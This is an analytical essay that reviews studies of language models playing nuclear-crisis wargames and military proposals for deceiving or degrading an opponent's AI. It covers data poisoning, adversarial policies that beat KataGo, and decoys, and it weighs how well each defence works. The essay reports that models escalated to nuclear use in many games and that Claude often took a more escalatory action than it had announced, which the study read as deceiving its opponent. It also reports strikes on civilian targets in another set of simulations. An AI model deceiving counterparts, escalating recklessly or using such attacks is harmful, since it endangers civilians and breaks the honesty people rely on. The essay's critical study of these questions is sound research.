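The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but 14 is far outside that range. The same software produced war in 5 per cent of runs or 70 per cent, depending on a sentence or two of instructions. Readers can learn little about a model from its escalation rate unless they also know what instructions it was given.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in two-player games as leaders of fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

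In every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of these actions, but the simulation gave each one a number, up to 1,000 for all-out war. A formula then determined who had gained territory. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, but the game had set moves and fixed rules, which made it closer to chess than to a seminar wargame.

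In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target. The table shows the results for each model. The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
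|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when losing badly.

### Accidents made by the software

Payne also reports that 86 per cent of the games contained an unintended escalation. A rule of the simulation produced these escalations, so the figure doesn't measure the models' errors. When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the software sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The opponent saw the higher action and couldn't know that it was an accident.

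By a rough calculation, the rule alone can produce such a figure. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions to which the opponent had a chance to respond, or about 13 per game. If each had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, about 75 per cent of games would contain at least one (1 − 0.9¹³), and with a 15 per cent chance, about 88 per cent would.

The rule also caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one game the model had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes, and in the other a final nuclear warning. Some of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe these wars as the model's choice, but the main text is clear that only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once.

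The 95 per cent figure needs a smaller correction for the same reason. It appears to count the actions that took effect, so it may include games in which an accident turned a threat into a strike. It also includes every action above the tactical threshold on the scale, two of which are threats against cities rather than strikes. The share of games with a deliberate nuclear strike may therefore be somewhat lower, although the models' explanations make clear that they often chose one.

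### How sophisticated was the reasoning?

Payne sees sophisticated reasoning in these results, not a failure of reasoning. The models tried to deceive their opponents, formed detailed pictures of them and reflected on their own weaknesses. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. Payne thinks Claude was building trust in order to exploit it.

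Some of the quoted reasoning supports him. Before one final turn, Gemini perceptively noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike. It still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only threaten, and it lost the game. Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar in research agents, which could identify a problem and still not act on it.

The study's design may have made the models' reasoning look more sophisticated than it was. Payne describes the models' assessments of their opponents as unprompted, but the first phase of every turn required them. The models had to judge their opponent's honesty, their opponent's ability to predict them, and their own self-understanding. They also had to give an announcement and an action separately, which encouraged them to consider making the two differ.

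The scale is also a problem, because the paper's overall measure of consistency treats an action as matching an announcement if the two are within 50 points. All 11 conventional options, from a diplomatic protest to total conventional war, lie between 3 and 100, so a leader who announced a border probe (50) and launched an all-out conventional attack (100) would count as consistent. Higher up, neighbouring options are usually 100 points or more apart, so a difference of one step counts as a mismatch. If the breakdown by level uses the same test, the scale's uneven spacing accounts for part of Claude's apparent switch from honesty to deception. The spacing can't explain why Claude's mismatches at the middle and high levels were nearly always upwards. Sorting by the action taken partly explains this, because the highest actions are the ones most likely to exceed what the model had announced.

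The models' forecasts have the same problem. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. Comparing them with a simple rule that the opponent will repeat its last move would better show how much insight they required. The large errors mattered most. In 11 per cent of its forecasts, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponent's action by at least 200 points, which is roughly the distance from a full conventional assault to a nuclear detonation meant as a warning.

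### Reading an opponent from recorded games

Asking questions about games that have already been played is a more controlled way to study this skill. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 400,000 recorded battles from MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargaming platform. It has 424 questions on understanding the situation, 420 on modelling the opponent and 364 on choosing a policy. The opponent questions concern a player's attitude to risk and reward, and link psychological traits to types of decision and visible behaviour.

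Recorded games reliably show what the opponent did, which a planner never knows in advance, but they are less reliable evidence of what the opponent wanted. A player who rushes a hill may like taking risks, may have miscounted the defenders, or may be drawing attention away from another attack. If a test question accepts only one of these explanations, a model that treats all three as possible could lose marks.

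Yin and colleagues also recruited about 150 volunteers, from beginners to national-level players and instructors in military strategy. On the questions about the situation, people scored 79.9 and the best model, Doubao-v1, scored 58.2. Doubao came close to people in judging units' relative positions (71.3 per cent against 80.1). In analysing the situation as a whole, people scored 85.9 per cent and no model exceeded 37.5.

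The models' scores on that last task are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so it probably had only 24 questions. With so few, a score of 37.5 per cent has a margin of error of about 19 points. The models' ranking on this task therefore means little, but the gap between them and people is too large to be chance. The models also had to interpret images of the battlefield, and they are now several generations old. A current model might misread a map much less often, but it would be useful to know whether it also understood the battle better.

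### Experts who played the same game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the best early comparison of models with experts in a crisis. Its 214 participants had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academic research, and worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the team set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, after the weapon had misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia, the team planned what to do next. Lamparth and colleagues gave the same scenario to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with a single model writing a whole team's discussion, and simulated 80 games for each setup.

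For 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 and the experts did not differ significantly in how often they chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. A sample of 48 human teams can miss a real difference, so these results don't prove that the models agreed with the experts, and it is odd that the weakest model came closest. Agreement also wouldn't show that a model chose well, because the researchers designed the scenario to have no best response.

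This study's results are more mixed than Payne's summary, which says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. The table shows how often teams acted aggressively in the second move.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
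|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

This study is valuable because it includes experts' results. Experts in the same position were nearly as aggressive as GPT-4, whose figure of 99 per cent would look reckless without that comparison. The models differ more after a restrained start, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o returned to aggression more often than people did. GPT-4 did so 73 per cent of the time, which is within the margin of error of the experts' 65 per cent.

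The way people reached a decision was harder to imitate. Simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the actions they chose.

That last result seems to contradict the hawk and dove results in Snow Globe, as Hogan and Brennen note. But Snow Globe gave its hawks and doves a goal, while the other experiment gave its pacifists and sociopaths a temperament and left the president's orders the same. A model may follow a stated goal closely and still be poor at working out what a certain kind of person would do, which is the more important ability if it is to stand in for an enemy commander.

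### What escalation shows

Payne's game rewarded frequent nuclear use, which would be bad judgment in a real crisis. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was wider. A lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. The models didn't see the numbers, but they saw the territory change and could learn what worked. GPT-5.2 held back in the games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models.

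The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, allies would desert a leader who backed down. In another, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that uses nuclear weapons after reading this is roughly following the briefing.

The effect of deadlines has a similar explanation. The opponent can't retaliate after the last turn, so a strike then is less risky than it would be earlier. That may be enough to explain why GPT-5.2's median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing in scenarios without a deadline to threats against cities in scenarios with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully isolate the effect, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, including the one about striking first.

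The rules don't explain everything, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found a similar spread in 90 simulated crises. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. Drinkall doesn't claim to measure these decisions against correct answers, but the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, whoever is winning. A count of such attacks is therefore better evidence of poor judgment than a count of escalations.

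It is still reasonable to criticize the models in Payne's game for mostly accepting its scoring, which defined success as territory. A president who gained a province by using nuclear weapons would probably not call it a victory, and a good adviser would say so. Maloo found the same habit in office tasks, where models took requests at face value. On this reading, the models may have reasoned competently about how to win the game while failing to question how it defined winning.

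Payne also considers the possibility that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He suggests, too, that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because history contains only crises that ended without nuclear use. Games between models can't be used to tell which of these ideas is right. Human players also know that nobody dies in a simulation, so even experts may take risks in a wargame that they would refuse in office.

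### A human control group

Payne's models played only one another, so the obvious next step is to have people play the same game, with the same briefings, actions, scoring and accidents. If experienced officers also reached nuclear use in nearly every game, the game would be the main cause. If they did so much less often, the models' dispositions would matter more. Even 21 human games could reveal a large difference. The models reached nuclear use in 20 of their 21 games. If people did so in 12, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. If people did so in 17, the result would be inconclusive. These odds treat the games as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is when the same few players and scenarios recur.

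If people used nuclear weapons less often than the models, that would still not prove that the models reasoned badly, because people might ignore the score out of habit or decency. A second version of the game could test whether the models were reasoning badly or following the score by counting any nuclear strike as a defeat for the side that made it. If the models then stopped using nuclear weapons, they had been following the score. Continued strikes would be much harder to attribute to the rules.

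Some of the people should also play against models without knowing which opponents are human. Payne's models learned to work out the intentions of opponents that wrote and reasoned much as they did, but a person may bluff in ways that no model in the tournament tried. The models' forecasts in those games would directly test whether they can work out a human opponent's intentions.

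## Proposals for exploiting an opponent's reasoning system

A military might try to make an opponent's AI fail, since people can bluff in ways that a model has never encountered. Military writers use the term counter-AI for measures meant to mislead, degrade or defeat an opponent's AI systems. Some of them propose not only hiding tanks from cameras but also confronting an AI system with situations that it will misinterpret. The idea is plausible because language models have trouble with vague and contradictory problems, but an enemy may not be able to exploit every weakness that a researcher can measure.

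### Four targets

The proposals differ in which part of a decision they are meant to corrupt. The table applies them to the river, assuming that the attackers use an AI planning system and the defenders want to mislead it.

| Target | General aim | Possible result at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and recognition | Make the system detect something false or miss something real | It counts more defenders at the ford than there are |
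| Data and training | Corrupt or withhold the information the system learns from or consults | It relies on false records of how the defenders usually fight |
| Reasoning | Lead the system from correct facts to a wrong interpretation | It takes an ordinary withdrawal for a trap, and the attackers wait |
| People | Make users trust the system when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right | After several false alarms, the commander dismisses a correct warning |

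Only the attack on reasoning depends directly on the system being weak at ill-structured problems. If a decoy produces a false count at the ford, even a perfect planner may choose the wrong crossing. A successful decoy is therefore weak evidence that the system reasons badly.

### Chinese writing on counter-AI warfare

The Defense One article *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes what China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 the newspaper *PLA Daily* argued for attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power all at once. Attacks on data would change what sensors detect and insert false or corrupted examples into the opponent's data. Attacks on algorithms would use logical tricks and specially made inputs to confuse a system or send it on fruitless searches. Attacks on computing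 power would range from strikes on data centres to electromagnetic noise that ties up the opponent's computers.

This is doctrine about what forces should try to do, and it doesn't establish what works. The attacks on algorithms come closest to targeting reasoning, but Singer and Graham report no measured result for them.

Their most concrete example is a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground. The Blue force fired on what looked like Red's artillery and seemed to be winning. The exercise controllers then announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its firing units. Red's commander explained that decoys had misled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and that Blue had revealed its positions by shooting at them.

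The result is striking, but it comes from a single exercise, and the explanation comes from the winner. No second Blue force fought without AI, so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed to the defeat. Dummy guns fooled human observers long before computers existed. The failure was also in recognizing the batteries as fake, since firing at them would have made sense if they had been real.

Most of the other Chinese examples also concern recognition. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment began mixing real and fake targets in its drills, and a 2024 study considered how underwater vehicles could ignore acoustic decoys. Chinese companies sell camouflage, inflatable radar vehicles and equipment that generates false signals. They also sell software for testing and protecting AI models, and Singer and Graham think this software could help its users learn to attack other people's models.

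### American and Australian proposals

In an opinion article for C4ISRNET, Chuck de Caro, a former researcher for the US Defense Department, calls for an American doctrine of AI countermeasures against China. He proposes polluting the data that language models use, looking for design flaws that reflect how the Chinese military communicates, exploiting its leaders' biases, and disabling the computers themselves.

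De Caro's main analogy is chaff, the strips of foil that Allied aircraft dropped in the Second World War to blind German radar. Chaff worked because radar of that time could not easily distinguish foil echoes from bomber echoes. Language model developers, however, can filter a model's data and compare sources, and de Caro does not measure how much pollution would get past them.

His idea about design flaws is more relevant to reasoning. It rests on Conway's law, the observation that organisations design systems that copy their own patterns of communication. As evidence he cites Google's Gemini, whose image generator produced historically absurd pictures in February 2024. That episode suggests developers can build their own assumptions into a model, but it doesn't show that an enemy could work out those assumptions from outside and predict a military planner's mistakes.

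A study by RAND, an American research organisation, is more cautious. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, RAND expects AI to make forces easier to find, and better deception to offset some of that advantage. It recommends that the United States invest in new tools for deceiving AI-enabled sensors. RAND presents this as a preliminary assessment, and the study also concerns recognition.

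The closest proposal to an attack on reasoning comes from an essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. It argues that Australia cannot outspend China on AI and should specialise in making AI unreliable. It suggests two ways to do this. A "data desert" would deny an opponent's systems the information they need. "Inverse logic" would mean acting so unexpectedly that those systems waste computing power on improbable possibilities until people have to take over. The essay calls both ideas ready for immediate use, but it is an opinion piece and reports no test of either.

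### An argument with five premises

None of these writers sets out the full case for exploiting ill-structured situations. It needs at least five premises:

1. The opponent relies on an AI reasoning system for a decision that matters.
2. The deceiver knows a weakness in that system.
3. The deceiver can present the system with a situation that triggers the weakness.
4. The resulting error is predictable and useful to the deceiver.
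5. No person corrects the error in time.

The plan works as intended only if all five hold. Suppose each has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it do. Then

chance of success = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or 17 per cent. For an even chance of success, each premise would need a probability of about 87 per cent. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, but it shows how a plan can sound convincing at every step and still probably fail.

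A 17 per cent chance of success may justify an attempt that takes few resources and does no harm if it fails, but it is a poor basis for a defence that fails unless the enemy's computer makes the expected mistake.

### Does the opponent rely on the system?

Militaries use language models. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's generative AI platform, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The US Navy also wants its warships to carry language models that keep working when communications fail. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support military decisions.

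But people can use a system without relying on it. Many of those 1.5 million people use it for routine office work, and the American brigade at Fort Polk let models draft its orders but not choose its courses of action. Misleading those models might have produced a confusing draft without changing where the brigade fought. A deceiver has to know which decisions depend on the system, and an opponent has good reason to keep that secret. The premise is becoming more plausible in general, but that is little evidence that it holds for a particular headquarters.

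### Finding a weakness in a superhuman player

The best measured evidence that a very strong system can have an exploitable weakness comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, in games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position but could not read the network's internal settings.

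The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best human players, although it loses to amateurs. It wins by drawing KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo lost less often when it searched further ahead, but it still lost most games. It lost 97.3 per cent of games when it took 4,096 search steps per move. With ten million steps, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

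Go is about as well-structured as a problem can be. Both players see the whole board, the rules are complete and the result is definite, yet KataGo was still exploitable. An opponent therefore doesn't need an ill-structured situation to exploit a strong system.

The structure of the game even helped the attackers, because they could play as many games as they liked and each result showed whether a trick had worked. Nobody can rehearse thousands of times against the enemy's planning system at a real river. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go. That may be true for the defender, but a reliable trick is also harder for the attacker to find in those settings.

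Access to the target matters a great deal. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Against two other superhuman programs that it had not practised against, it won 6.1 per cent of its games with Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent with ELF OpenGo. Those win rates are remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat, but too low to rely on in battle.

The attack worked better against other Go programs once a person understood it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot and also beat Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn a method on a public system and use it on a private one. This would be easier if a military built its planner on a freely available language model, although the military's own data, instructions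 and tools could change how the model fails.

### Getting the situation in front of the system

A Go program receives every move exactly as the opponent played it, but a military planning system receives only what sensors, analysts and other programs pass on. Scouts might miss an ambiguous movement at the river, or a staff officer might summarise it as "enemy withdrawing" and remove the ambiguity. The deceiver usually can't find out which of these happened.

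War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* gives a first-hand account of a successful deception. In January 2025 a soldier fighting near Pokrovsk in Ukraine made a false radio call, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Two minutes later a drone filmed Russian soldiers coming out to check the trench he claimed to be in, which revealed that they held it. The soldier, who has since founded a company that develops decoys, says he observed a human reaction. He proposes that similar methods would affect automated systems but has not seen this happen, and he adds that not every chain from sensor to weapon is automated.

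### A predictable and useful error

In Go, any serious blunder by KataGo helps its opponent, because one player's loss is the other's gain. In war, one side's error doesn't necessarily help the other. Suppose the defenders feed the enemy's planning system false evidence that a ford is heavily guarded. The system might recommend the bridge, where the defenders are waiting, or it might recommend shelling the ford and the village beside it. The same factual mistake could lead to either recommendation, but the defenders want only the first.

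The Forge essay predicts that enough strangeness will paralyse an opponent's AI. The available evidence suggests that confident errors are more likely. KataGo kept playing and rated its position as winning, and models in WARBENCH that received contradictory intelligence usually followed one report without becoming more cautious. The essay also warns that erratic behaviour may lead a system to take aggressive, high-risk actions, so a deceiver can't count on either paralysis or aggression.

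Language models also often give different answers to the same question. A deceiver who finds that a copy of the model makes a useful mistake in 60 of 100 trials still doesn't know whether the enemy's system will make the same mistake when it counts.

### Plans against an opponent that searches for a reply

Two papers by the same team try to measure how well a plan holds up when the opponent looks for a strong reply. Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues (2026), in *AdvPlan-Bench*, generated 150 synthetic scenarios from five templates, including maritime interdiction and humanitarian evacuation. Each has a fixed plan for the Blue side. Red either draws one reply at random or draws eight and keeps the best. A formula scores every plan on its effectiveness, cost and risk:

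quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

Blue's advantage is then

advantage = (Blue's quality − Red's quality + 2) / 4

so two equally good plans give 0.5. With one reply from Red, Blue's average advantage was 0.518. With the best of eight it was 0.486, and with the best of sixteen 0.480. In a simplified combat simulation, Blue's wins fell from 90 to 82 per cent, or from 135 scenarios to 123.

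Red's score in the formula doesn't depend on Blue's plan, so the same Red plan would be the best reply to every Blue plan, and a searching opponent can't exploit a particular plan's weaknesses. Drawing eight plans raised Red's average quality from 0.163 to 0.288. Dividing that increase by four gives 0.031, which accounts for almost the whole fall in Blue's advantage. The experiment mainly confirms that the best of eight plans tends to score higher than one picked at random.

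In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) report nearly the same result on 50 scenarios, with Blue's wins falling from 92 to 82 per cent. The two papers use the same method and code repository, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Neither tests a live language model. The "LLM-policy" in AdvPlan-Bench is a fixed local program that writes its answers in the format a language model would use.

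Kapanova and colleagues say that their benchmark provides no evidence about real decisions. They also report that an early version stored a description of how each scenario was framed but never used it to generate the plans, so a test of sensitivity to framing returned exactly zero. Anyone testing a planner against deception should check for the same mistake, because a system will look perfectly robust if the deception never reaches it.

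A better benchmark would make the value of Red's reply depend on Blue's plan. For example, blocking the bridge should help Red much more if Blue has committed to crossing there than if Blue is heading for the ford. Researchers could then measure how much Red gains from knowing Blue's plan, or from knowing which model wrote it.

### Will a person correct the error?

A person checking KataGo's moves would probably have prevented its defeats, because people can easily handle the positions that beat it. The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught their models' mistakes. Singer and Graham report that the PLA also keeps people in command and trains them to notice and overrule bad advice from AI. An American plan to exploit Chinese systems would therefore have to get past officers who expect such attempts.

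Human analysts do not always provide an independent check, though. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system that combined signals intelligence with public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Such mistakes can occur without any enemy causing them, so attempts to measure deception should not assume that every error is the result of it.

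Time pressure makes people less likely to correct the system's errors. A commander with an hour can send someone to look at the ford, while a ship's crew with seconds to respond to a missile may have to accept what the system reports. But decisions made in seconds are mostly about recognising and tracking objects. Campaign planning involves more ill-structured reasoning and usually leaves people more time to challenge it.

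### Recognition and reasoning

Most of the evidence for counter-AI concerns recognition. The decoys at Zhurihe, the drone drills, the underwater study and the commercial camouflage are meant to make a system misidentify what it detects. Even the Go results are partly about recognition. Tseng and colleagues describe the weakness as a failure to represent ring-shaped groups properly, a feature amateur players easily learn. KataGo's search relies on the resulting faulty evaluations, which may be why so much extra search doesn't fully correct them.

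Much less of the evidence concerns how a reasoning system interprets an ill-structured situation. The contradictions in WARBENCH affected language models' plans, but no opponent chose those contradictions. AdvPlan-Bench has an opponent but no live model. Tseng and colleagues note more generally that adversarial inputs can make large language models fail badly. None of these works measures all five premises together, or shows a deceiver using an open-ended military situation to cause a chosen mistake in an opponent's planning system.

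A simulated campaign with fictional forces would be a safe way to test the idea. One team would state which error it expected from a planning model and how that error would help the team, then try to mislead the model. Another team would face the same model without trying to deceive it. If the expected error was no more common in the games with deception, the first team would have found only the model's ordinary unreliability. Adding human reviewers to half the games would show how often people corrected the error.

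### Errors that hurt the deceiver

An attack on an opponent's AI can succeed technically and still leave the attacker worse off. A simple estimate of its value is

value = p × G − q × H − C

where p is the chance of the useful error and G the gain from it, q is the chance of a harmful error and H the harm, and C is the cost of trying. Suppose a deception at the river has a 17 per cent chance of delaying the enemy by six hours, and a 10 per cent chance of provoking an attack that costs the defenders eight hours. The expected gain is 1.02 hours and the expected loss 0.8, which leaves about 13 minutes before any costs. If the chance of a harmful error is 15 per cent, the expected result is a loss.

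Measuring harm in hours also understates it when the error is a strike on a hospital or a false nuclear warning. Models escalated readily in some simulated crises, although the rules of those games often encouraged it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI could affect escalation, trust and the ability to identify who was responsible. It notes that researchers have paid little attention to these dangers. An attacker may intend only to hide a convoy, but a government that finds its warning system corrupted may suspect preparations for a much larger attack.

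The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* takes a calmer view, based on interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises. It concludes that military AI does not create fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability, and that escalation will depend on the damage done rather than on whether a system uses AI, but that the speed and opacity of AI increase the risk of misperception. These are expert judgments about hypothetical cases, so they can't show how a real government would react. They do suggest that the danger depends more on the target than on the method, and that misleading a truck-scheduling system is far less dangerous than misleading a missile-warning system.

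The attacker's own systems may share the weakness. Language models on both sides learn from much of the same public text, so de Caro's proposal to pollute that text could also damage American models and harm the civilians who use them. The United States, with 1.5 million daily users on one military platform, has a lot to lose if countries try to corrupt each other's language models. Even a country that never attacks anyone can use research on a weakness to protect its own systems.

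### Defending against deception

The Go researchers also tested whether a program can learn to resist this kind of attack. KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the ring attack in December 2022, and by May 2023 a new version had won all 50 games in one test against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against that version at 4,096 search steps per move.

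Tseng and colleagues tested a later version of KataGo and two other defences. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The table shows how often the defended programs lost to attackers trained specifically against them, at 65,536 search steps per move.

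| Defence | Games lost to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of known attacks (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 78% |

No defence was enough, but in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. After those rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of its games when the program searched 512 steps per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. A military deceiver who can't practise against the updated system may find that a trick stops working after one or two uses.

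Ordinary reviews of a military planning system may not reveal how easy it is to deceive. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, describe an early US Army planning program called CADET. Nine officers graded plans by CADET and by human staffs without knowing which were which. CADET averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the humans 4.4, a difference easily explained by chance. The judges never felt that CADET paid too little attention to the enemy, although it had no means of reasoning about deception.

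A better test is to stage deceptions. *PLA Daily* recommended in April 2025 that commanders train with misleading scenarios to practise spotting and overruling bad advice. Singer and Graham similarly want American units to include real and fake targets in every major exercise. They also point to existing US research programmes on deceptive inputs and on hidden flaws planted in models. Training with deceptions also needs cases where the advice is sound, or officers may learn to reject good advice.

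RAID, a programme that the US research agency DARPA began in 2004, aimed to detect deception partly by working out which explanation of the evidence would help the enemy most if the staff believed it. Kott and Ownby describe this as a goal and report no results. When a column seems to be heading for the bridge, it is still useful for a language model or a staff officer to consider whether the enemy would benefit if the staff believed that.

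The most useful protection is a check that doesn't depend on the planning system's information. Suppose a deception fools the system 50 per cent of the time and would fool a reviewer with separate sources 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools both 15 per cent of the time. If the reviewer reads only the system's summary, it could fool both close to 50 per cent of the time. For the attackers at the river, a scout who goes to look at the ford may be more useful than a second language model that reads the same reports.
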